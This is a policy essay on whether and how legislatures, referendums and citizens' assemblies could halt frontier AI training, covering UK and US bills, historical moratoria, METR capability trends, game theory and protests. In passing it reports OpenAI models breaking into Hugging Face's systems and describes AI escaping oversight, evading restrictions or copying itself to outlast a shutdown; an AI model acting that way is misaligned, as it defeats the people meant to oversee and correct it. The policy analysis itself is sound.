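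When time runs out, a clerk reads the titles of the remaining bills, and a single MP can block any of them by shouting "Object". Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) records that the Multi-Storey Car Parks (Safety) Bill was blocked this way on that date. A bill with the same title was in the queue again on 13 November 2026, 13 places below Sobel's. Somebody may have objected to Sobel's bill too, or he may have postponed it himself. There is no sign of a vote on it, and it was not among the 28 bills that UK Parliament listed for 4 December.

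Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule start near the back of the queue because 20 MPs win priority in a ballot at the start of each session. According to Parallel Parliament, a bill is unlikely to progress unless it is high on the order paper or nobody is expected to oppose it. Private members' bills have still changed British law on serious matters. Sydney Silverman's ended hanging for murder in 1965, and David Steel's legalised most abortions two years later. The government was officially neutral on both bills but found extra time for them. Sobel would need Burnham to do at least the same for his bill.

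Some people think a private member's bill is the wrong way to decide such a large question, even with extra time. The Institute for Government's *The public must be properly engaged before assisted dying legislation returns* argues that assisted dying deserves more than this system offers. The same is true of a bill that could put researchers in prison for life. Before a government bill on AI, officials would normally consult the public, estimate the costs and test the definitions with lawyers. A backbencher working from a campaign group's draft can't match that. But ministers who refuse to introduce their own bill have little reason to object that Sobel's was poorly prepared.

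### The Sanders and Casar bill

Two weeks after Sobel's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, explains that the bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, starting as soon as the bill became law and lasting until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

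| | ControlAI's British draft | The Sanders and Casar bill, per Stan and Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security by defeating or getting round the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | AI that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
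| Current work it would stop | Automated AI research, and work designed to improve four dangerous skills | Work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and on systems with any of six listed traits |
| End date | None | None for the ban; for the pause, when the new department is staffed and has set rules |
| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |

Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares the proposed ban's 20-year sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison shows how dangerous the sponsors think superintelligence would be, but a court can identify a nuclear weapon much more easily than a superintelligence.

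The condition for ending the pause could cause problems for both sides. If Congress created the department but refused to fund enough staff, a temporary pause could last for years. A president who disliked the pause could quickly fill the posts with people from the industry, who might write lenient rules within months. Because the condition is administrative, the department could meet it without anyone learning how to control the systems, which is a problem for campaigners who want training to stop until it is safe.

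The bill has very little chance in its present form. Trump opposes a slowdown, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Forty-one senators can usually block a bill before it reaches the president. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it.

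### Would the definitions cover today's AI?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason, an American libertarian magazine, that the Sanders and Casar bill would outlaw AI that companies already have. The bill defines a "precursor" as any characteristic that could lead to superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed one of them. The six include the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. When they announced the bill, the sponsors said that today's models can do both. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent, and that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once, without defining it.

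If the bill is worded as Schlangen describes, his main point is hard to rebut. A university researcher who kept a copy of a capable model to study its weaknesses would seem to "possess" a banned system. Supporters could reply that the bill covers today's models on purpose, because its sponsors think those models are already too dangerous. That position is coherent, but a bill with that purpose needs a different title, because people who tell a pollster that they want to ban superintelligence may not expect to lose the coding assistant they use at work.

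The British draft has a milder form of the problem. It would not ban a model just for having one of the four dangerous skills, but it would ban automated AI research, which companies have already started. On 30 November Burnham quoted to MPs a letter in which the AI Security Institute told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A court might take years to settle how much of the research an AI system would have to do before the company using it broke the law. A security company that trained a model to find weaknesses in its clients' networks might also worry, because the same training could make the model better at breaking into other people's. The draft requires ministers to keep the burden of the safety precautions in proportion to the risk, but the ban on automated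 research has no such limit.

Superintelligence is no easier to define. In January a minister called the definition "the subject of ongoing debate", according to Westminster Brief. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026) records that Lord Tarassenko preferred a Google DeepMind scale, which runs from level 1, where AI is about as able as an unskilled person, to level 5, where it outperforms everyone. The scale is useful for research, but a criminal court would need to know which tasks count. Chess programs, for example, have beaten every human for years, but nobody wants to ban them. The American phrase "most domains or tasks" raises the same question, since the answer depends on who lists the tasks and which people the AI is compared with.

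ControlAI's definition is based on what a system could do to the state, rather than on comparisons with people. This is closer to what its supporters fear but harder to test in advance, because the only conclusive test would be a disaster. A legislature has to choose between banning only the finished system and banning the steps that lead to it. With the narrower ban, it may be unable to prove that anyone is building such a system until it exists. The broader ban would also catch ordinary work, because many of the steps are useful in themselves. Campaigners who are confident that superintelligence would kill everyone will prefer the broader ban, but legislators who doubt it will not, and they are unlikely to agree on a wording until they have argued about the danger.

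### Two halts that voters chose

In 1978 Austria had a finished but unopened nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna. Opposition had grown during public debates that the government held to reassure people. Protesters could not force a referendum, because only parliament could call a binding one. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, used his parliamentary majority to call the vote, partly because the main opposition party would not share responsibility for opening the plant.

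On 5 November, 50.5% of voters rejected a law that would have allowed the plant to start. The margin was about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, and turnout was 64%. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some conservatives who did not oppose nuclear power may have voted no to get rid of him. He stayed in office and won a larger majority six months later.

Parliament voted unanimously that December to ban nuclear power stations unless another referendum approved them, even though the result had been close and party politics had made it less clear what voters wanted. The ban went well beyond the referendum question, which had concerned a single plant. The owners kept Zwentendorf ready to start until 1985 in case politicians changed their minds. The Chernobyl disaster came a year later, and in 1999 Austria made the ban part of its constitution.

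Swiss campaigners had more power because they could force a vote with 100,000 signatures. An alliance of farming, consumer and environmental groups collected enough to propose a five-year moratorium on genetically modified crops and animals in agriculture. The government and parliament advised voters to reject it. On 27 November 2005, 55.7% of voters approved it, including a majority in every canton. The moratorium still allowed research and the sale of approved imports if they were labelled.

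The Swiss government then paid for a large research programme on the benefits and risks of genetically modified plants. Parliament extended the moratorium once to wait for the results. In 2012 the researchers reported that they had found no danger to health or the environment specific to genetic modification. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway, and has kept doing so, most recently to 2030. Farmers liked being able to sell their food as free of genetic engineering, and few consumers were asking for modified food.

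A five-year halt has therefore lasted for more than 20 years without a second popular vote. Opponents of an AI pause could fairly cite this as evidence that temporary halts tend to become permanent. But Switzerland has also let one expire. In 1990 voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants and, on the same day, rejected a plan to abandon nuclear power. In 2003, 58% of voters rejected a proposal by campaigners to extend the moratorium. Switzerland got much of its electricity from nuclear plants, whereas Swiss shoppers would not miss the crops covered by the five-year halt. Frontier AI has hundreds of millions of users, so in this respect a halt to it looks more like the nuclear case, and supporters of a halt might struggle to renew it.

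Swiss voters have also been readier to accept narrow halts than broad ones. In 1998 two-thirds of them rejected an initiative that would have banned genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms and patents on both. Seven years later they approved a temporary halt limited to farming, though opinion had also had time to change. In a vote on AI, a two-year pause on training runs above a stated size would probably do better than a permanent ban on anything that might lead to superintelligence.

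### A popular vote on AI training

A halt on AI training would be harder to verify than the Austrian and Swiss halts. Zwentendorf was one building, and anyone could tell whether it was running. Swiss inspectors can test crops in a field for modified genes. A company can spread a training run across several sites, on computers that may be used to answer customers' questions the next day. The largest runs use as much electricity as a town, so a big data centre would be difficult to hide, but an outside observer can't tell what it is being used for. The register of computing suppliers in ControlAI's draft is meant to solve this, and it would depend on customers describing their work honestly.

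The number of operations is the easiest measure to put on a ballot paper because engineers can calculate it before a run starts, but a limit based on it is likely to go out of date. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a limit that stopped the strongest models in one year might allow equally strong ones a few years later. A referendum could approve the principle and leave an agency to adjust the limit, but voters would then be trusting officials with much of the decision. Zwentendorf's opponents did not face this problem because the definition of a power station was unlikely to change.

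A national vote would also not stop training abroad. Austrians had this problem too, since Czechoslovakia went on to build reactors at Temelín, about 50 kilometres from their border. Still, they avoided the risk of an accident at their own plant, whereas superintelligence built abroad could harm people who voted against it as badly as anyone else. Switzerland has the easiest route to a binding vote but no frontier company, so a Swiss halt might mainly show other governments that voters would support one.

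Supporters and opponents of a halt would also disagree about which mistake voters could correct. The Austrian plant remained ready to operate for years after the vote, and a later government could have held another. PauseAI would say that a country can always resume training, while nobody can undo the creation of a system that people cannot control. A patient waiting for a treatment that AI might help to find would say that a delay can't be undone either. A yes-or-no vote doesn't let voters express how they weigh these two risks.

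### Decisions short of a halt

Parliaments can write more detailed rules than a ballot paper allows. The British government's current position includes some elements of such rules. On 30 November Burnham proposed four principles for international discussion: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good. Byrne, a member of the committee questioning him, asked whether the companies would go along with them. Burnham replied that the principles came partly from conversations with leading figures at the laboratories, including Anthropic, some of whom thought intervention was needed. None of the four would stop a training run by itself, but a government could attach consequences to them.

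Legislators could write into law the sort of condition that an assembly might recommend, requiring a developer to stop training if independent testers found a specified danger. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories, which would help because outsiders may otherwise see a model only when it is nearly ready for release. Legislators would have to decide whether a positive test stops training automatically or only allows a minister to stop it. An automatic rule is harder for a company to lobby against at the last moment, but a badly designed test could halt harmless work. A minister can use judgement but may back down when a company threatens to leave.

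Under a licensing system, nobody may train a large model until a regulator agrees. Governments already license nuclear reactors and new medicines, and the charters in the Sanders and Casar bill would be a form of licensing. Such a system can be almost as strict as a ban if the regulator demands proof that nobody can supply, or have very little effect if it approves everything. Campaigners who win a licensing law would therefore still have to fight over its conditions. The European Union's AI Act is milder. It uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that need extra testing and incident reports, but developers do not need permission to train them.

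Legislators who can't agree on whether a halt should be permanent can give it a review date. Silverman's Act of 1965 suspended hanging for murder for five years, after which it would return unless both Houses voted to keep the change. Supporters of abolition therefore had to win again, which they did in December 1969, when Parliament had several years of evidence on the murder rate. If an AI halt lapsed unless Parliament renewed it, the industry could end it just by delaying the vote. Campaigners could prolong it the same way if it continued until Parliament ended it. To guard against both, a government could require a vote by a fixed date and publish the test results it would rely on well beforehand.

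Emergency powers would not restrict training until something went wrong. Sobel worked with ControlAI on an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister, as a last resort, order data centres in Britain to shut down in an AI emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. The amendment defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to be capable of all three, so this definition is narrower than the American bill's, which a system can meet by satisfying either of its two parts. When Narayan described the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in September, he listed duties to manage cyber threats but did not mention a shutdown power.

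A minister who opposes a halt could consistently accept this amendment, since it would restrict nobody until an emergency. The objections are practical. A shutdown could do serious damage, because data centres also run hospital records and bank payments, and it would not stop a model that had already copied itself elsewhere. Parliament would also want to prevent ministers from using an emergency to avoid a vote. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and within 30 days in any case. ControlAI's longer bill places much looser limits on ministers. A minister could order a company to stop dangerous work for up to six months, even if it had broken no law, and then renew the order after giving Parliament written reasons. MPs would not get a vote. A separate power to suspend work by companies suspected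 of breaking the law has no maximum period. Requiring a vote within a week would barely slow the government, and a halt ordered by one minister could then continue only if Parliament agreed.

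## Do speed and international rivalry put a halt beyond democratic decision?

Parliament could vote on an emergency shutdown within a week. MPs would need months to examine a lasting halt, and longer if they waited for a citizens' assembly to report. Some people conclude that democratic bodies cannot make this decision, either because AI will have advanced before they finish or because a country that stops will give the lead to a rival.

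### How far AI moves in a year

Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared legislators to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. He wrote that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. He accepted that governments often have good reason to be slow, because their powers are grave.

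The best-known measure of the pace comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would grow roughly tenfold during a twelve-month process. The best public models reached about 27 hours on METR's newest tasks, so the best models a year later would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

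The pace used to be slower. In January, METR (2026) estimated the long-run trend at one doubling every six or seven months. The difference between that pace and the current one matters a lot for any process that takes longer than a consultation.

| Process | Length | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's data centre consultation | 10 weeks | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
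| Irish assembly's sittings on abortion | 5 months | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| Year-long inquiry | 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Ireland, from first sitting on abortion to referendum | 18 months | 32 times | 5.9 times |

The doubling time is fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% error would turn the tenfold increase into between eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons of individual models were much less certain.

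A tenfold longer horizon does not mean ten times the ability, though, let alone ten times the danger. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR adds in its January note that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that a model that succeeds half the time is no use for work that has to be right.

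Real office work is also messier than tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's benchmark with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. For the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Time horizons are still relevant to risk because breaking into a network or designing a weapon takes many steps, and a model that can complete longer projects could do more damage if somebody misused it or lost control of it. But they don't measure how likely misuse or loss of control is, or whether safeguards improved during the same year.

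The pace could also increase before an assembly reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

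A year-long assembly would therefore finish with an out-of-date briefing on what AI can do. Its members' views on how much risk to accept for the sake of new medicines would probably stay current longer, because those depend less on the latest model. Leaving the public out does not guarantee speed. The British government has held no assembly on AI, and it has still not produced the binding rules it once planned.

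### Standing panels and triggers

A permanent assembly would save the months that organisers spend recruiting people and teaching them the basics. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes several juries chosen by lot, each covering a subject such as safety or the economy, and claims that they could reconvene quickly enough to keep up with technology. That is plausible for a second meeting, but members would still need time to hear opposing witnesses on whatever had changed. Lobbyists would also have more reason to target permanent members, who after a few years might think more like officials than like the public. Replacing a third of the members each year would reduce both problems, but recruiting and teaching the new ones would use up some of the time saved.

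A halt that depends on test results needs no deliberation in a crisis, but somebody has to choose the level that triggers it. An assembly might want training to stop before any model reaches a time horizon of 100 hours. If testing a model and confirming the result takes two months, horizons would grow by nearly half in that time, so the trigger would have to be about 68 hours. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human timings could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Allowing for that error as well lowers the trigger to about 30 hours, barely above what public models have already reached.

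A cautious trigger might thus stop training almost at once, and a less cautious one might go off too late. Triggers can still be useful, but members have to decide which error to risk, and should not leave that decision to engineers as if it were a technical detail. They should also avoid relying on a single number, especially since METR warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### How Cambridge paused first and deliberated second

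The remaining option is an interim halt, like the one Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed on some recombinant DNA research in 1976.

The city council held two hearings to overflowing audiences. After the second, on 7 July, it voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. The moratorium covered only experiments that federal guidelines assigned to P3 or P4 laboratories, the two most secure kinds, and experiments classed as less dangerous continued. A P3 laboratory controls entry and keeps its air pressure low so that air flows inwards, and a P4 laboratory adds air locks and showers.

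Some activists thought this was far too little. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides, and that the experiments still under way had no physical barriers. The group wanted a national moratorium, with no fixed end date, until the country had developed democratic procedures, reassessed the dangers and found alternative techniques.

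James Sullivan, the city manager, appointed a review board in August and explained his choices in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had advised him to combine supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. He refused because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He also rejected a board of biologists, since the dispute had begun among scientists and he doubted he could find any without a view. He chose residents "from different walks of life" instead.

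The health commissioner chaired the board at first. Other members included a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun, an infectious disease doctor and two former city councillors. Sullivan picked them himself, so the board was not a modern citizens' assembly, and a city manager who wanted a particular answer could have chosen people likely to give it. Science for the People counted nine appointments to the board, a student newspaper reported eight members by the end, and Cambridge Day, a local news site, gives seven.

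The council asked the board a narrow question, whether P3 experiments might harm public health in the city, and left out whether people should alter genes at all. The board had considerable powers to answer it, and could hire consultants, see laboratory plans, request reports from the universities' safety committees and take questions from residents. According to Cambridge Day, members met twice a week for four months and ran the proceedings like a jury, with arguments from both sides.

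They reported unanimously on 21 December that the research could go ahead in P3 laboratories under the federal guidelines, with extra local precautions. The most important precaution required researchers to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work. Meselson's one reservation was that the bacteria requirement was stricter than P3 experiments needed.

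When the council received the report in January, Mayor Alfred Vellucci tried to extend the halt by 90 days, but councillors agreed to only 30. At the final meeting on 7 February 1977, he proposed banning the research altogether and lost. He then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's rules, but filed an affidavit recording his opposition (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

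The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made those rules law. Laboratories had to train their staff, test altered organisms for resistance to antibiotics, try to detect whether bacteria had escaped into workers' bodies and report any unusual illness. A new city committee would inspect the laboratories. Violations cost $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory responsible. The ordinance forbade anything more hazardous than the board had approved, so the temporary halt on the riskiest experiments became an indefinite ban.

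The process took seven months. It succeeded partly because elected councillors started the halt, limited it to the disputed work and had to vote each time they extended it. The halt also delayed little research. Dalton reported that Harvard's new P3 laboratories would not be ready until May or June anyway, although MIT already had some ready.

A frontier developer would lose much more. At the current pace measured by METR, time horizons increase nearly fourfold in seven months, and data centres would go on costing money while customers waited. Supporters of a halt would see preventing that increase as its purpose. Research that continued during the halt would be a harder problem for them. If engineers spent seven months finding better training methods, the first model afterwards could be a bigger jump than any before it. An interim halt that covered only large training runs would therefore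 delay progress by less than its length.

An interim halt also gives opponents of the technology a reason to postpone the final decision, as Vellucci tried to do. Cambridge's 30-day extension is a reasonable model for dealing with such attempts.

In 1980 councillors revived the board, after more than three years of inactivity, to study whether companies should be allowed to use DNA techniques in manufacturing (McKibben (1980), in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). A government could keep an AI assembly on call in the same way. This would be cheaper than a permanent assembly and would let members return when the facts had changed.

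Barbara Ackerman, the councillor who got the rules passed, thought a total ban would be pointless. If scientists couldn't do the research in their laboratories, she said, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

### Company leaders who want to slow down

In AI, the equivalent of Belmont is another company or another country. The heads of the leading companies say they keep going because of these rivals, though several now want to slow down. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Sam Altman paused OpenAI's model training. Axios reported that he later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

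On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers must slow the improvement of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He said AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. He also promised independent evaluators continuing access to Anthropic's systems, similar to an employee's. Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right."

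None of them was asking for what PauseAI wants. Amodei expected progress to continue and still seem fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he set out principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily, and argued that the question was both whether to build AI and how.

The commentator Dave Karpf thinks executives should not set the pace of AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He added in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was not worried enough to delay the sale. Amodei may be sincere, but a leader who benefits from a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position is a poor choice to design it.

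### The stag hunt

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) gives the fullest answer to the objection about rivals. Hélène Landemore had published a three-tier plan for public deliberation a month earlier, and Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first digital minister. The paper begins with a race between companies inside a race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules for the race between companies. If the two governments slowed down together, companies would lose that excuse.

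Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter could leave and catch a hare, a certain but much smaller meal, but the stag would then escape. Every hunter prefers the stag, and settles for a hare only if they stop trusting the others to stay.

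In their analogy, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make frontier AI safe, and the hare is the temporary lead a country or company gets by racing alone. The invented numbers below show how this works for two countries. Each pair gives country A's payoff, then country B's.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A knew what B would do, it would do the same, because slowing gives A 4 rather than 3 when B slows, and racing gives it 2 rather than 0 when B races. If A is unsure, let p be the probability it assigns to B slowing. Slowing is then worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is better only when p is above two-thirds, so a country that wants a shared slowdown will still race if it has moderate doubts that the other will slow.

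Landemore and Tang conclude that rival countries need assurance more than coercion. If each country could see the other holding back, it would be more confident that the other would cooperate, and they would not need a world authority to force them. Assurance requires both verification and a witness all parties believe. They think the access Amodei and Altman promised is a start on verification, but the companies hire the evaluators and choose the safety thresholds themselves, which would not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

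METR's October assessment of Anthropic supports them on this. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That concern is understandable, but it is also a real obstacle to verification, because evidence that would convince Beijing of what an American company is doing might also help Chinese companies catch up.

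Assurance becomes harder with more players. If a company has four rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the company can be only 66% confident that all four will, which is just below the threshold in the table. Every developer near the frontier matters, though a small rival that is years behind may not.

### When assurance is not enough

The argument fails if a country would rather win than share a slowdown. If A's payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, A does better by racing whatever B does. No amount of trust would help, because A is no longer racing out of fear that B might cheat. B can see this and will race too, so one country with this preference is enough to prevent a joint slowdown.

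President Trump has talked as if the United States would rather win the AI race than join China in a halt. In September he told reporters that the country was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). A president might say that as a bargaining tactic, or because he believes China would never slow down, in which case he could still prefer a joint halt if he thought one were possible. But he described winning as the goal in itself, and governments should not plan as if he didn't mean it.

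Penalties could restore the stag hunt. Suppose other countries would punish A for racing alone by taking away 2 points. If A were certain to be caught, its payoff would drop from 5 to 3. If inspectors might miss the violation, they would need to catch A more than half the time to make slowing the better choice. Verification and coercion therefore depend on each other here, and assurance alone, which Landemore and Tang prefer, works only when both sides already prefer slowing together to racing alone.

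Beliefs about danger can also change the payoffs. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone would assign 0 to every outcome in which anyone races, so it would see nothing to gain from a lead. One that thought the danger imaginary might assign 10 to winning. A trusted scientific assessment could therefore do more for a shared slowdown than a promise from either side.

The payoffs also depend on who is in power, and voters could elect a president who values a lead less. Hendrix found that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though the pollsters worded the question differently. A legislature should therefore weigh rivalry as a reason to hesitate over a unilateral halt, but rivalry doesn't justify taking the decision away from the legislature.

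A parliament could also pass a halt that takes effect only when named countries adopt one too. This would avoid giving those countries the lead, but the halt might never take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs 44 specific states to ratify it, and 30 years later it is still not in force. Most nuclear powers have nevertheless stopped testing, so an agreement can influence governments it has never legally bound.

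### Who could act as a witness?

Landemore and Tang want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Landemore had already argued in Fortune in 2023 for worldwide public deliberation on AI. At least neither Washington nor Beijing would have reason to suspect such an assembly of serving the other.

The Global Citizens' Assembly began in New York in September 2024, with support from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and other countries. Patel and Wilson (2025), who are both involved in running it, write in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that it would deal with climate change first and planned to start on AI in early 2026. The assembly can deliberate and publish its conclusions, but state backing does not oblige any government to act on them.

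The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025 and opened it to every member state. The United Nations says the forum is meant to exchange good practice and encourage common approaches, which gives it no power to order a halt. Its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists recurring themes such as unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children, but not a halt. At the meeting, a UN scientific panel published a preliminary report that described harms to children and women and called for urgent guardrails (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*).

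Campaigners for public participation want to attach a Citizens' Track to the Dialogue, so that local assemblies and global deliberation feed into what governments discuss. The idea comes from a similar track at the COP30 climate talks (Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance*, 2026), and the campaigners launched their own at a meeting in Geneva on 7 July. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026) calls for shared evidence that local groups can use and for lasting links between those groups and international bodies. By September the organisers were holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies, but Citizens' Track on AI still described itself as a campaign, and its mandate comes from its supporters, not the UN.

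Neither body is yet the witness that Landemore and Tang have in mind, and their plan faces serious objections. The first is that a global assembly would have a weak claim to order a company in California to stop, because it would be as unelected as a national one and have no parliament to confirm its recommendations. It would need less authority to report what it had seen, but lay members cannot tell what a data centre is computing, so they would depend on expert inspectors. Their main contribution would be to judge whether the inspectors were honest and had seen enough. They might do this in private under an oath of secrecy, as jurors sometimes do, which could also help with evidence that companies want to withhold. A government would then have to trust members' discretion as well as their judgement.

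Including people from authoritarian states would also be difficult. If an assembly of 100 mirrored the world's population, about 17 members would come from China and four from the United States. Chinese members might fear punishment for contradicting their government, and secret ballots would hide their votes but not what they said in discussion. Officials might also choose the members themselves instead of leaving it to the lottery. Leaving China out would exclude the people whose presence could make the result credible in Beijing. In Washington, opponents of a slowdown would probably point to the four American seats and dismiss the assembly.

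Enforcement is the hardest problem. Karpf observes that monitoring works in banking because regulators can impose serious penalties, which an assembly cannot. If an assembly reported that a country had secretly resumed training, this would embarrass a government that wanted to be trusted, but might not bother one that wanted to win. For a report to have consequences, governments would need to agree before the halt began how they would respond to a breach, such as by cutting off supplies of advanced chips or resuming training themselves. Each country's legislature could debate and vote on those responses in advance.

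## How should institutions treat campaigns that break the law?

A legislature may need years to decide on a halt, and some campaigners do not think they have that long. In November 2025 Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at a San Francisco college for more than 40 years, was awaiting trial for helping to block the doors of OpenAI. She saw a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years", according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. Five months later a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive. Both feared extinction, but it would be a serious mistake for institutions to treat them alike.

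### From hunger strikes to a firebomb

Most protest against AI companies in 2025 and 2026 was lawful, including the hunger strikes, since fasting on a public pavement is not a crime. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI fasted outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters for 30 days in 2025. He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to AI development. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that Amodei did not respond and that Reichstadter stopped because his "body was beginning to shut down". Two men held shorter fasts outside Google DeepMind's London office that September. A hunger strike puts heavy moral pressure on its target, but it endangers only the striker. A parliament should not hold a hearing because someone may starve, since hearings would then go to whoever could fast longest.

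Stop AI's blockades were nonviolent but illegal. The group lists three from September and October 2024, two at an OpenAI entrance and one in the road outside its offices. On Saturday 22 February 2025, when the offices were closed, members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they were on private property and could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors* (2026). They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chains.

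In June 2026 a jury convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours. The judge then dismissed one, interfering with a business, because of free speech concerns, her lawyer told Gazetteer SF (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) called her the first person believed to have been jailed for an anti-AI protest. She may be the first to serve a sentence for one, but Reichstadter had already spent time in the county jail in December 2025 after allegedly breaching an order to stay away from OpenAI.

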